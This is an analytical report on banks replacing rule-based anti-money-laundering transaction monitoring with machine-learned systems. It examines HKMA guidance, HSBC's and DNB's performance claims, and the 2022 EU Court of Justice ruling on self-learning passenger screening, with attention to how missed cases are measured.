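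The news site finews.asia asked in *HKMA Wants Banks to Upgrade Financial Crime Systems With AI* whether things would be different this time. It also noted that the deadline would probably fall close to a visit from the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards and evaluates how well countries follow them.

### What banks do before a model closes alerts

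Most of the HKMA's guidance on testing describes practices it saw at banks and approved of. The April 2024 review sets no sample size, maximum error rate or minimum length for a parallel run.

| Practice | What HKMA found | What it can show about missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Validation before launch | General, often with an independent party | Depends on the test cases |
| Parallel run with existing controls | At some banks, early in deployment | Cases that only one system catches |
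| Sample checks of closed alerts | At banks whose models close alerts | Suspicious alerts wrongly closed |
| Below-threshold testing | One of several common ways to set thresholds | Cases just short of an alert |
| Periodic review | Every 12 to 24 months, sometimes also after events such as a surge in alerts | Depends on what the bank tests |

The most detailed example is a retail and corporate bank that the 2023 report calls Bank B. Its rules still raise the alerts, and a model scores each one using past alerts and analysts' verdicts on them, customer data, and warning signs such as a recently opened account. The model closes the 7% of alerts that score below a set level. Each closed alert stays "dormant" for 90 days, and the bank reopens it if preset conditions are met. Staff also check a sample of closed alerts by hand, correct any wrong scores and use the corrections to retrain the model.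 According to HKMA, the new process saves each investigator one to three hours a day.

This is suppression, and the sample checks are the best evidence of how many more cases the bank misses as a result. Suppose the invented bank, whose rules raise 20,000 alerts and catch 400 suspicious cases, also closes 7% of its alerts, or 1,400. If analysts review 300 of those at random and find nothing suspicious, the 95% upper bound is about 14 suspicious alerts of the 1,400, or 3.5% of the 400 cases the rules catch. Random sampling takes far less work here than across all the activity that never produced an alert, because there are so few closed alerts.

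The HKMA does not say how many closed alerts Bank B samples or how many turn out to be suspicious. It reports that low reopening rates helped give the bank confidence in its model. A low rate is reassuring only if the preset conditions for reopening an alert would catch what the model missed. For example, if the bank reopens an alert only after another large cash deposit, the alert stays closed when the launderer switches to small transfers.

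The April 2024 review describes a bank with a similar process that tracks the percentage of alerts its model closes incorrectly. That is probably the most useful safety measure in HKMA's reports, and a supervisor could easily set a limit on it. But it covers only alerts the rules had raised, and HKMA doesn't give the bank's figure.

Both the training data and the sample checks depend on analysts' judgement, which is not always sound. HKMA's *Regulatory feedback and updates* (2026), a set of slides for a seminar in March, lists "alert clearance without sufficient justification" under transaction monitoring in its feedback on private wealth management and high-end money laundering. If analysts have been too quick to dismiss alerts about large deposits by wealthy customers, a model trained on their decisions will learn to treat such alerts as harmless. If the colleague who checks the closed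 alerts has the same habit, they will probably agree with the model.

### Explanation, retraining and later versions

Banks must also be able to explain their models. Bank B built a tool that shows how risk factors combine into an alert's score. Bank C, another bank in the 2023 report, requires its data scientists to write a plain summary of the model's output. These explanations help analysts challenge a score they think is wrong. They are less useful when the model closes an alert, because nobody reads the explanation unless the alert is in the sample.

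When the model's output departs from what Bank B considers normal, staff investigate the cause and retrain the model. This check should catch a broken data feed or a sudden change in customers' behaviour. It may miss a new laundering method that the model does not detect, because the output would look much the same as before. HKMA says banks generally understand this limit of models built on past data.

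Before updating its model, Bank C runs the current and revised versions on the same data and compares measures such as the false-alarm rate. This is a sensible way to choose between two versions, but because it compares each version only with the previous one, small losses in performance could build up over several updates, as they can in successive non-inferiority trials, unless the bank also compares new versions with an older baseline.

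### A higher conversion rate

HKMA wrote in the annex to the September 2024 circular that banks using AI had achieved a higher "STR conversion rate without compromising system effectiveness". An STR, or suspicious transaction report, is Hong Kong's equivalent of the American suspicious activity report, and the conversion rate is the share of alerts that lead to one. The annex gives no figures for this claim and does not define effectiveness. The claim is also weaker than the one in the circular, where HKMA calls the new systems more effective, because a system that does not compromise effectiveness could be only as good as the rules.

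The conversion rate is close to precision, so it reflects false alarms but not suspicious customers who never triggered an alert. The table adds a poor learned system to the two systems at the invented bank, where 1,000 cases are suspicious. Its figures hold if analysts report every suspicious case they review.

| System | Alerts | Reports | Conversion rate | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 20,000 | 400 | 2% | 600 |
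| Learned system | 8,000 | 500 | 6.25% | 500 |
| Poor learned system | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 800 |

The poor system has the highest conversion rate because it flags only the most obvious cases. A real bank would not know the figures in the last column, but it would see reports fall from 400 to 200, which should be a warning sign. The rate is therefore much more informative when a bank publishes it with the number of reports. Even then, a rise in crime could keep the number of reports steady while the system missed a growing share of cases.

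The rate can also rise without any improvement in detection. Analysts might become more willing to file reports. HKMA also describes banks combining alerts from rules into a single review of each customer, which may change what the bank counts. A bank that files 40 reports from 1,000 alerts has a rate of 4%, but if it combines those alerts into 500 reviews and counts reviews instead, the same 40 reports give a rate of 8%.

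In Bank C's early trial, a model scored alerts from the existing system, and 80% of those it scored as high-risk led to a report. That is a very good result for an alert queue, since the usual figure for rules is 2 to 5%, according to research. But it doesn't show how many suspicious alerts received lower scores. Suppose 40 of 1,000 alerts are suspicious, and the model gives a high score to 25 alerts, of which 20 are suspicious. The 80% figure would be correct, but the other 20 suspicious alerts would have lower scores. A bank would miss those 20 if it closed low-scored alerts instead of having analysts work through the whole queue.

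### What HKMA offers on missed cases

*Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (HKMA, 2026), a collection of case studies published in June, provides better evidence. One case is about an unnamed global bank that monitors more than a billion transactions a month with an AI system it developed with a cloud provider. The bank reduced false positives by 60% and detected two to four times as much suspicious activity. To switch systems, it had to show several regulators that detection would be "at least as good as under the previous systems".

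This is an equivalence claim, and the reported gain in detection supports it much better than a conversion rate would. If the bank applied the same standard to both systems and the amount of crime stayed the same, missed cases must have fallen. The HKMA does not explain how the bank made the comparison, what period it covered, or what the regulators accepted as proof. The result also does not show whether the new system caught every case the rules had caught. At the invented bank, a new system could catch 800 cases where the rules caught 400 and still miss 50 of those 400.

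Another bank in the same collection was looking for shell companies and money mules, whose accounts criminals use to pass on their proceeds. Its model gave a high-risk rating to 42% of customers whom its rules had rated medium-risk. The bank escalated 70% of these customers for investigation and ended its relationship with 40% over concerns about financial crime. The 40% may be a share of the whole group or only of those investigated, but even in the second case the bank dropped 28% of the group. This is good evidence that its rules had underestimated the risk of many customers. HKMA gives no matching figure for customers whom the rules rated high-risk and the model rated lower, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model underestimated the risk of others.

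Banks can learn about missed fraud more easily than missed laundering, because fraud victims often complain. One bank in the 2023 report tracks its false-negative rate for fraud. Bank B, which added a fraud model to its rules, identified confirmed frauds that it would previously have missed. Successful laundering itself rarely leads to a complaint, but fraud victims can lead police to the mule accounts that received their money.

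Hong Kong has unusually good data for checking what banks miss. A public-private taskforce on fraud and money laundering helped identify more than 21,000 previously unknown mule accounts in 2022. In its February 2024 letter, HKMA described a pilot project on mule networks that helped it see how quickly and effectively different banks responded "when attacked by the same threat". HKMA could use such accounts to estimate what share each bank's monitoring had already flagged, and compare the results before and after banks adopted machine-learned monitoring. It does not appear to have published such a comparison.

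HKMA's *Banking Stability*, a review of its work in 2024, gives some results for the whole sector. Reports prompted by shared intelligence rose by 303%, and the criminal proceeds that the authorities restrained or confiscated rose by 34%. HKMA credits faster information sharing for these increases, so they are not evidence that learned monitoring works better than rules.

### Adoption since 2025

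According to the law firm HSF Kramer's (2025) summary of HKMA's circular of 19 November 2025, 48 institutions had assessed whether they could use AI in transaction monitoring, and the vast majority agreed with HKMA that it was useful. Over 30% had already adopted it, and HKMA expected the share to pass 80% within 12 to 24 months, according to an AI-generated summary by another law firm, Timothy Loh LLP's *Supporting Artificial Intelligence Adoption in AML/CFT* (2025). If these percentages refer to the 48 institutions, at least 15 were using AI and HKMA expected that number to reach at least 39.

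HKMA saw banks taking two approaches. Some reorganised their data and moved from relying on rules to a broader analysis of each customer, which HKMA calls the holistic approach. Others used the building-block approach, adding AI to particular steps, mainly detecting risks and ranking alerts. The adoption figures therefore include both banks that retire rules and banks that only change the order in which analysts read alerts. Banks that retire rules are much more likely to start missing cases they used to catch.

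A bank can adopt a holistic approach and still keep its rules running. A regional bank in the June 2026 collection kept its transaction monitoring system and added a model that ranks the alerts, then a broader risk score for each customer. HKMA wrote in the same collection that the future is "not the elimination of rules" but their use alongside other methods. A bank like this one can adopt AI, as HKMA prefers, without losing any existing detection, provided that analysts still review the low-ranked alerts.

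HKMA sent the collection to banks on 22 June with a circular, *Supporting Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026). It told them to keep their plans under review and report progress when asked, and announced a workshop on agentic AI the next day. In the collection, HKMA noted that banks mostly used agentic AI to summarise cases, sort alerts and draft text, and that few used autonomous agents in their core detection. It asked why banks were not yet using agents as supervised assistants that look for links between accounts and test theories about them, while people set the risk limits and decide when to escalate a case.

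An agent that wrongly dismisses alerts adds missed cases, just as a scoring model does, though HKMA describes the current uses as gains in efficiency. Raymond Chan, HKMA's executive director for enforcement and anti-money laundering, told the Asian Financial Forum 2026 that AI applications now sometimes make decisions. The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026) reports that Chan said HKMA would never accept a bank's excuse that the machine had caused a control failure. Buying the system from a vendor does not change this, according to the law firm Tanner De Witt's *Technology Risks and Rewards from Process Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

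### Who has to justify their choice

In practice, a bank that kept its rules had to study machine-learned monitoring, put the study before its board and send it to the HKMA, which had already said that machine-learned monitoring was better, although no HKMA circular formally puts the burden of proof on such banks. Chan writes twice in the foreword to the June 2026 collection that "standing still" is not an option. A bank that wants a machine-learned system already has the HKMA's general approval, but it still has to validate its own model.

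There is a good case for this pressure. Banks often keep rules that nobody has shown to work, simply because the rules are already in place. U.S. Bank ran a badly limited system for years without an adequate independent validation. Banks also have reasons to avoid a comparison that might expose old failures, and a supervisor that makes every board consider the question reduces the temptation to delay. The HKMA adds that a bank can retrain a model much faster than staff can write a rule for a new laundering scheme and set its thresholds. If learned systems do detect two to four times as much as rules, waiting for perfect evidence lets a lot of laundering through.

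The risk is that the replacement gets too easy a test. HKMA has already announced that these systems have proved better, so it has less reason to look for evidence that some have not, and banks know which answer it hopes to hear. The agreement of most of the 48 institutions is therefore weak evidence. The case studies are also weak evidence, because HKMA chose them to encourage adoption and promised in the 2024 circular to share banks' "success stories". Banks whose models missed too much would also be unlikely to volunteer for the next collection.

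HKMA also asked for a feasibility study, in which a bank can show that it has the data, staff and money for a learned system without testing whether the system would catch more than the bank's rules. The best time to test this is while the rules are still running, because once a bank switches them off, it can no longer easily see what they would have caught in new transactions. HKMA could ask every bank, whether it uses rules, a model or both, to check its monitoring against cases that came from police or other banks. Before retiring its rules, a bank could report the results for both systems.

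In June 2026 the HKMA told boards to expect "clear evidence" that AI was improving detection while reducing unnecessary alerts. It said supervisors wanted greater effectiveness, not merely efficiency. It did not say how banks should measure detection, so a bank could still offer a higher conversion rate as evidence.

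## HSBC and the Norwegian bank DNB: what banks' own comparisons measured

On 17 December 2021 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined HSBC Bank plc £63.9 million for weaknesses in its rule-based transaction monitoring. In the second half of 2021, HSBC also began monitoring its British retail customers with a machine-learned system built with Google. HSBC has since said that this system finds two to four times as much suspicious activity as the rules, with about 60% fewer alerts.

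### What was wrong with the rules

The FCA's decision notice covers the eight years to 31 March 2018, during which HSBC monitored hundreds of millions of transactions a month. Until 2014 the bank did not consider whether its scenarios, its rules for detecting particular laundering patterns, covered the relevant risks. After 2016 it failed to carry out timely risk assessments for new scenarios. It also did not properly test and update its thresholds, or check that the data in its monitoring systems were accurate and complete.

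According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, HSBC failed to maintain a list of its correspondent banking relationships, in which it handles payments for other banks, so some relevant data never reached the monitoring systems.

These findings concern checks that HSBC should have made, and the FCA could establish them without estimating how much laundering the bank had missed. According to Mishcon de Reya, the notice also describes two customers. One was a company director involved in a tax fraud, whose account received 16 suspicious deposits in a single day. The other went to prison for smuggling cigarettes, and the bank failed to detect this or close the account. These cases illustrate the faults but don't show how often the system missed something. Money Laundering Bulletin's *HSBC fined UK£63.9m for catastrophic transaction monitoring failings* quotes the notice as stating that transactions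 "in the millions in volume and billions of pounds in value" went unmonitored or were monitored incorrectly, though most of those payments were presumably innocent.

HSBC did not dispute the findings and settled early, which reduced the fine by 30% from £91.4 million. The National (2021) reported that the bank pointed to its investment in "new and market-leading technologies". A learned system can help with coverage and thresholds because it doesn't need a separate rule for every pattern, but it cannot check payments that are never fed into it.

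### A monthly score for each customer

HSBC calls the system Dynamic Risk Assessment. Its core is Google's AML (anti-money laundering) AI, which gives each retail and commercial customer a monthly risk score (Google Cloud, *AML AI overview*). The score runs from 0 to 1 and comes with a list of the groups of features that contributed to it, such as unusual incoming wire transfers (Google Cloud, *AML output data model*). In the UK, each monthly run looks back over 24 months and involves 8 billion transactions across 63 million accounts (Katkov, 2023, *HSBC*, a case study for the research firm Celent).

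May (2023), an HSBC executive, wrote in *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC* that the system recognises suspicious activity "without us telling it what to look for". Nobody writes a rule for each pattern, but the model learns from past investigations, especially those that ended with a suspicious activity report or with the bank dropping the customer. According to Google Cloud's *Lifecycle of a risk case*, these investigations can begin with an alert from an older system, a referral by an employee or a request from outside the bank. A bank can also open "exploratory" investigations to improve the model's data. These can supply examples that the old rules never flagged, but it is unclear from HSBC's public accounts whether it used any.

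The product does not cover trade finance, foreign exchange or capital markets, so a bank like HSBC has to monitor those by other means.

### Where "two to four times" comes from

HSBC's *Annual Financial Report* for 2022 made the more modest claim that the tool identified suspicious activity twice as fast as the previous process and reduced "case volumes" by 60%. The claim of two to four times more suspicious activity seems to have first appeared on 21 June 2023, when Google Cloud (2023) launched AML AI as a product for other banks. Google explained in a footnote to the press release that the figure compared the number of suspicious activity reports filed under the new system with the number from "a similar period" under HSBC's rules.

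May gave more detail that November on Google's website. HSBC had compared the 12 months after the system went live with the 12 months before, adjusted for seasonal effects, and excluded the first month after launch because a backlog of detections might have distorted the result. After the switch, it found about twice as much financial crime in commercial banking and almost four times as much in retail banking.

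The meaning of the 60% figure has changed. HSBC applied it to cases in its annual report, while Google and May applied it to alerts. In HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime*, it became "60% fewer false positive cases". Whether the figure refers to alerts or false alarms matters little here. According to Google's press release, about 98% of rule-generated alerts never lead to a report, so 1,000 alerts would produce 20 reports and 980 false alarms. With 60% fewer alerts and two to four times as many reports, the new system would raise 400 alerts and produce 40 to 80 reports, and false alarms would fall by 63 to 67%. Cases are harder to compare because a bank can merge several alerts into one case.

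Both companies benefit from these figures. Google uses them to sell the product on its page *Anti Money Laundering AI*, with the note "As measured by HSBC". HSBC helped develop the product and, having been fined for its old monitoring, had reason to show that it had improved. In June 2026 HSBC (2026) announced a new multi-year partnership with Google Cloud that includes work on financial crime.

Katkov's case study states that neither company sponsored it, but its account of the results relies on HSBC and gives no test data. The unnamed global bank in HKMA's June 2026 collection is very probably HSBC, because the description and the figures match. If so, HKMA repeated the bank's claim without adding new evidence for it. No outside body appears to have published a check of the comparison.

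### Other reasons the count could rise

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the new system from the effects of other changes between the two years. HSBC also changed how it investigates alerts. Olivier Franses, who runs the bank's financial crime detection in Asia, said in an interview in *Shedding Light on HSBC's Use of Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Samtani, 2025) that junior staff used to handle the early stages and pass on the riskier alerts. Now a skilled investigator handles each alert from start to finish. Such investigators might well file reports on customers whom the earlier process would have cleared, even if the alerts were the same.

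Nish Ranatunga, HSBC's head of financial crime risk models, said that the bank was finding more than twice as many reportable cases as under its rules, and that this was likewise "not just because of the machine learning capability" (O’Donogue, 2025, *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system*). Ranatunga also credited the decision to invest and the room this created for improvements.

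Catching twice as much as the old rules would also be a smaller achievement than it sounds if those rules were still poor. Retail customers moved to the new system in the second half of 2021, so the year before the switch began well after the period covered by the FCA's notice. HSBC was still repairing its monitoring after March 2018, and it has not published evidence of how good the rules were by 2020.

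Even so, ordinary changes in crime and better investigators are unlikely to explain a fourfold increase in retail banking, so the learned system probably finds considerably more suspicious activity than the rules did.

The comparison cannot show which customers the rules would have caught and the model misses, because the two systems processed different years' transactions. HSBC should have some evidence on this. According to Katkov, it tested the model on British data in the first half of 2021, before going live, and it requires the model to outperform the existing system in each new country before switching. This is stricter than requiring the model to be no worse. But HSBC hasn't published the results or said what counts as outperforming.

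Google's software can produce part of the missing evidence. Google Cloud's *Evaluate a model* explains that the software can back-test a model at different numbers of investigations a month. In one of its invented examples, the model finds 48 of 60 known cases, and 51 with more investigations. If all 60 had begun as alerts from the old rules, the bank would know that the model would miss 12 of the cases those rules caught, or 9 with more investigations. U.S. Bank's managers preferred not to know how many more cases a larger staff would catch, but a back-test like this could also show that.

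The software also breaks the results down by type of laundering, but rare types have too few cases to measure the detection rate precisely. In another invented example, the model finds 3 of 4 cases of a rare type, so the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

### What HSBC told its regulators

Franses also said it was hard to convince regulators that the model covered particular risks. Under the old system, the bank could point to the rule for money that moves rapidly in and out of an account. The learned system has no such rule, and for some risks the bank had no past cases to test it on. HSBC argued that the model performed so well on known risks that it would also perform well on those without past cases.

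This argument is weak when the unseen risk differs from the known ones. A model that is good at finding money mules may still miss a company that overstates the value of its exports. HSBC could test the argument by training a model without any of its mule cases and counting how many mules the model still flags. If it flagged most of them, and the bank got similar results when it left out other types of risk, HSBC would have some reason to trust the method with a type nobody has recorded.

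The data problem the FCA found could be harder to notice under the new system. Franses explained that alerts from a rule-based system drop quickly when transactions go missing, so staff know something is wrong. A learned system can keep giving a customer a high score because of other information, which helps it catch that customer but hides the gap. HSBC added more data checks for this reason. Google's software also warns of missing values and of changes in the data since training. But if a type of payment had been absent from the start, the software would have no change to detect.

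### A test on cases the rules had found

Jullum and colleagues explained their 2020 comparison in far more detail than HSBC explained its own. Three of them worked at the Norwegian Computing Center, a research institute, and the other two at DNB, Norway's largest bank, which supplied the data. The data included transactions that DNB's rules had flagged between April 2014 and December 2016, and a random selection of ordinary transactions that nobody had investigated.

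They trained a model to predict whether DNB would report a transaction to the authorities. The model used about 1,100 variables, including the customers' background, two months of their transactions and the outcome of any earlier alerts. It was built with gradient boosting, which creates a series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of those before it.

The researchers trained the model on transactions up to June 2016 and tested it on 4,967 from the following six months. Of these, 2,410 were ordinary transactions. DNB had checked the other 2,557 and reported 147 of them. The model ranked all 4,967 by score, and the researchers counted how far down the list an analyst would have to go to find a given share of the 147.

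| Share of reported transactions found | Checks using the model | DNB's checks, scaled to the same share | Saving | Reported transactions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 1,565 | about 2,429 | 36% | about 7 |
| 80% | about 1,008 | about 2,046 | 51% | about 29 |

The scaling assumes that DNB would have found 95% of the reported transactions with 95% of its checks. This is fair to the bank because its alerts were not ranked. But according to the paper, the saving at 95% depends heavily on where the model ranks a few difficult cases.

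In the DNB study, the researchers chose 80% detection as the level at which to compare workloads, and all 147 cases had begun as alerts from DNB's rules. The study does not estimate how much suspicious activity either system would find in the bank as a whole. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of compliance technology, presents the 80% as a result, saying that the model "detected 80% of suspicious cases".

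The saving also probably would not last if the model replaced the rules. The paper predicts slightly better results in production, where a larger share of transactions would be ordinary and easy to tell from reported ones, but its accuracy scores suggest a problem. They measure how often the model ranks a reported transaction above one that DNB did not report, and are 0.907 for the whole test set and 0.822 among alerts alone. Since half the unreported transactions were ordinary and half were alerts, the score for ordinary transactions must be about 0.992. Even with a score this high, about 8,000 of every million ordinary transactions would on average rank above a reported one, and a large bank handles millions a day. The model is therefore much better suited to ranking the rules' alerts than to searching all of the bank's transactions.

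### Training on transactions nobody investigated

The researchers also tested how leaving certain transactions out of the training data affects the model. They trained each version of the model on the same number of transactions, so that none had the advantage of more data.

| Training data | Accuracy on all test transactions | Accuracy on alerts only | Share to check to find 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
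| All types | 0.907 | 0.822 | 31.5% |
| Without ordinary, uninvestigated transactions | 0.872 | 0.819 | 45.2% |
| Without investigated but unreported alerts | 0.852 | 0.706 | 37.3% |

A model trained without ordinary transactions did almost as well as the full model on alerts, but noticeably worse on the whole test set. A bank that tested such a model only on old alerts would not notice the weakness until the model started scoring everyone. The drop in overall accuracy is narrowly short of significant by the paper's own test, because the 90% intervals for the two scores overlap very slightly, but the increase in checks is large.

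Adding ordinary transactions does not solve the selective labels problem, because the researchers counted them all as legitimate although nobody had investigated them. If the model gave a high score to a launderer whom the rules had missed, this would count as an error in the test.

No later study appears to compare a bank's rules with a learned system in this much detail. The newest figures from HSBC concern a different system, which looks for networks of connected customers and uses software from Quantexa. Celent's *HSBC’s GSNA* (2026) credits it with a 360% increase in detection, which would be 4.6 times the earlier level, and 55% fewer cases, but doesn't explain how HSBC measured either. HSBC's *Technology* gives a group-wide total of nearly 137,000 suspicious activity reports for 2025, but that total doesn't show how much any one system contributed.

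### What a supervisor would still need

| Reading of "at least as safe" | HSBC's before-and-after figures | The DNB study |
|---|---|---|
| Total missed cases do not rise | Probably met where HSBC measured it | Not tested, because only the rules' cases counted |
| Every case the rules caught is still caught | No published evidence | Not met at either level tested |
| The system meets the legal duty | Not shown | Not tested |

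HSBC could still find out what it lost by replacing its old rules, if it has kept them and their thresholds. It could run them on a recent month of transactions and have analysts investigate a random sample of the customers whom only the rules flag. A supervisor would want the results broken down by type of crime and country, because a large gain in detecting British money mules could hide a loss elsewhere.

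DNB's comparison lacked evidence about suspicious transactions that the rules missed. Analysts could have looked for them by investigating the few hundred ordinary transactions that the model scored highest. The bank could then have weighed any they found against the 7 or 29 suspicious cases that the model missed.

Neither exercise would show whether the bank was meeting its legal duty. The regulations that HSBC broke required appropriate, risk-sensitive monitoring, and the FCA faulted the bank over coverage, thresholds and data. A supervisor judging the new system by the same standard would have to check whether payments from each part of the business, including those from correspondent banks, reach the model, and find out how the bank monitors products the model doesn't cover.

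## The EU Court of Justice on passenger data, 2022: when the law requires fixed criteria

The comparisons at HSBC and DNB measured how much suspicious activity a system finds and how many alerts it takes to find it. A court can also object to a learned system for reasons these figures do not address. On 21 June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, did so in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a case about the automated screening of air passengers. The CJEU (2022) had to compare fixed criteria with learned ones, and it held that the law on passenger data rules out self-learning systems that change their criteria without human intervention.

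### How the screening works

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send a national police unit the booking records of every passenger on flights into and out of the EU. The records include the itinerary, contact details, payment method and frequent-flyer status. Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the national law implementing the directive. That court referred questions to the CJEU.

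The unit's software compares the records with databases, such as lists of wanted people. It can also check them against "pre-determined criteria", which are meant to find suspects the police do not yet know. In *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the legal scholar Janneke Gerards quotes the European Commission's example of a passenger who flies a route common in drug trafficking, buys the ticket at the last moment and pays cash. These criteria work much like a bank's rules, and a match is like an alert. An official must review each match before the unit may pass it to other authorities.

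### Why the Court ruled out self-learning criteria

The Court relied first on the directive's wording. Because the criteria must be "pre-determined", the unit may not use machine learning "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process". Such modifications include changes to the criteria and their weights.

Suppose officials give a passenger three points for a last-minute ticket, two for paying cash and one for a suspicious route, and the software flags anyone with five or more points. On Monday, a passenger who pays cash and flies a suspicious route scores three. Overnight, the software learns from new cases and raises the score for cash to four. On Tuesday, the same booking scores five and the software flags it, although no official decided that cash should count for more.

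The Court also reasoned that, because AI can be opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program flagged someone. The official reviewing the match would then have little to check, and the authorities that supervise the unit could not easily tell whether the screening was lawful. Passengers might also lose their right to an effective remedy in court, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees.

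The Court was particularly concerned about whether people could challenge discrimination. The directive forbids criteria based on race, religion and similar characteristics, and the Court read this as also covering criteria that look neutral but disadvantage groups with those characteristics. *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula, Verfassungsblog, 2023) gives the example of a home address that stands in for religion or ethnic origin. A judge can ask why a written criterion mentions certain postcodes, but may not discover that the postcode mattered if a model has combined it with dozens of other details.

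Under the right to a remedy, passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to sue, but the authorities need not show them the criteria at that stage. Once a case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must have the same access, except where state security is under threat.

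The argument from wording applies only to this directive, and EU lawmakers could remove it by deleting "pre-determined". The argument about review could matter for other laws too, because it rests on the Charter right to a remedy, which ordinary EU legislation cannot override.

### Five wrong matches in six

The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, human review showed that at least five out of six people identified by the automated screening were wrong matches. The screening used database checks and pre-determined criteria, the methods that the Court allowed, so this figure is not evidence against machine learning. The Court used it to explain why human review was essential.

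If at most one match in six was correct, the screening's precision was no more than about 17%. That is well above the 2 to 5% that researchers report for banks' rules. The comparison is loose because the passenger figure includes matches with lists of wanted people, which officials can probably confirm or reject more easily than a suspicion of laundering.

Thönnes and Vavoula argue that high error rates are almost inevitable when a system searches hundreds of millions of journeys for a few serious offenders. Suppose 100 of a million passengers are offenders, and the software flags 90 of them and 1% of everyone else. It would wrongly flag 9,999 people, and more than 99% of its matches would be wrong. To lower that share to five in six, it would have to flag only about one innocent passenger in 2,200. Thönnes and Vavoula criticize the Court for never saying how many wrong matches would make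 the screening disproportionate.

The Court gave even less attention to missed cases. It accepted that possible "false negatives" and the many false positives might limit the system's suitability for fighting crime, but found it suitable enough because the screening had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. It did not estimate how many the screening had missed. This is understandable in a privacy case, since the screening harms the rights of people it wrongly flags, while smugglers it misses have no grounds to complain. Bank supervisors are more concerned about missed cases, at least when they penalize a bank for failing to report.

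The judgment also makes missed cases harder to measure. Once the first screening has cleared a passenger, authorities may request a new assessment only if new circumstances warrant it. A police unit would therefore probably struggle to justify investigating a random sample of cleared passengers. The Court also cut the period for keeping ordinary passengers' data from five years to six months (Thönnes, 2022, *A Directive altered beyond recognition*), so the unit could not back-test new criteria on most passengers from two years ago.

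### A model trained once and then frozen

A learned system can stay fixed while in use. Developers can train a model on past cases, have officials test and approve it, and then leave its weights unchanged until the officials approve a new version. The weights of the model in the DNB study did not change during its test. Gerards compares training such a model to taking a snapshot, and notes that the model soon becomes outdated if it cannot adapt to new data. Many models therefore keep updating themselves, which makes it easy to lose track of how they work.

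The Court's argument from the word "pre-determined" probably does not exclude a frozen model, because its weights are set before screening begins and it cannot change them by itself. Pre-determined criteria need not be permanent, since the Court requires officials to review them regularly and update them as circumstances change. Retraining a model once a year and testing the new version before approving it could count as this kind of review and update.

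The argument about review applies equally to a frozen model, because a model made of hundreds of small decision trees is no easier to understand once it stops changing.

| Type of system | Changes itself? | Can officials understand a match? | Likely position under the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Frozen, explainable model | No | Yes | Probably allowed |
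| Frozen, opaque model | No | No | Doubtful, because of the right to a remedy |
| Self-updating, explainable model | Yes | Yes | Probably barred by the wording |
| Self-updating, opaque model | Yes | No | Barred |

Legal scholars disagree about how far the ban goes. Some commentators praised the judgment for prohibiting self-learning algorithms, but Thönnes says that "strictly speaking" it does not. He reads it as prohibiting algorithms that can change their criteria without human involvement, algorithms too opaque for a court to review, or perhaps only those with both defects. In 2022 he thought this might cover most available AI software, but that later software might give satisfactory reasons for its results. He also warned that security agencies could get around the ban by choosing the right kind of system.

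Gerards finds the passage ambiguous and concludes that it seems to permit machine learning under very strict conditions. Thönnes and Vavoula call its exact scope "debatable", but think the Court clearly insists on meaningful human intervention. The Court followed its Advocate General, an adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide. Thönnes writes in an earlier article, *A cautious green light for technology-driven mass surveillance*, that the Advocate General wanted to exclude at least some machine-learning systems because they lacked transparency.

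Biltgen (2024), one of the judges in the case, later described the ruling in similarly qualified terms, saying in the speech *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions* that it excluded self-learning systems that can modify the assessment without human intervention. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) are more optimistic about AI in public administration. They argue in *Evolving AI-based automation* that automated decision systems using AI can be made to meet the requirements of the rule of law.

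The narrow reading fits the text better, because the Court described the excluded systems by their ability to change themselves. Even so, an agency with a frozen model would need to explain individual matches in a form that an official and a judge could check. Formal approval would not be enough, because an official who approves new weights every week without being able to tell what has changed provides human intervention but hardly any review.

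An agency could avoid most of this uncertainty by using machine learning only for research. If a model found that traffickers often combined late bookings with a certain connecting flight, officials could investigate the pattern, check it for discrimination and write it down as a criterion. They would lose some of the model's accuracy if that accuracy depended on combinations too complicated to write out.

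### What the new EU rules ask of banks

By contrast, the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation (2024/1624), which applies from July 2027, leaves the method of monitoring open, much like the Dutch law in the bunq case. Article 76 expressly allows banks and other firms to make decisions through automated processes, including profiling, or through processes involving AI systems (European Union, 2024).

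The EU's general data protection law limits that permission. It already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. As Biltgen discusses, the Court applied this restriction in 2023 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse someone a loan. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. By analogy, a vendor that sells money-laundering risk scores might be making such decisions if banks closed accounts almost automatically when the scores were high. A score that only sends a customer's file to an analyst is much less likely to count as an automated decision.

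According to CMS's summary, AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, also told firms in its June 2026 draft guidelines to consider whether machine learning or other advanced tools would help them detect laundering risks. A firm using such tools should be able to demonstrate and explain their role, functioning and outputs to the authorities. It should also keep reviewing its monitoring in light of past reports, new laundering threats and the system's performance. According to Abbott Pugh, the final version came out in December with a second set of guidelines, on how firms assess risks across their business.

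The passenger judgment calls for explanations to protect passengers, who may want to contest a match, while the draft calls for the bank to explain its system to its supervisor. Banks generally have to keep their reports secret from customers, so a customer may never learn of an alert. In that case, the supervisor is the only outsider who can question the alert, and is likely to look for missed cases as well as unfair alerts.

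### Why better detection does not settle the matter

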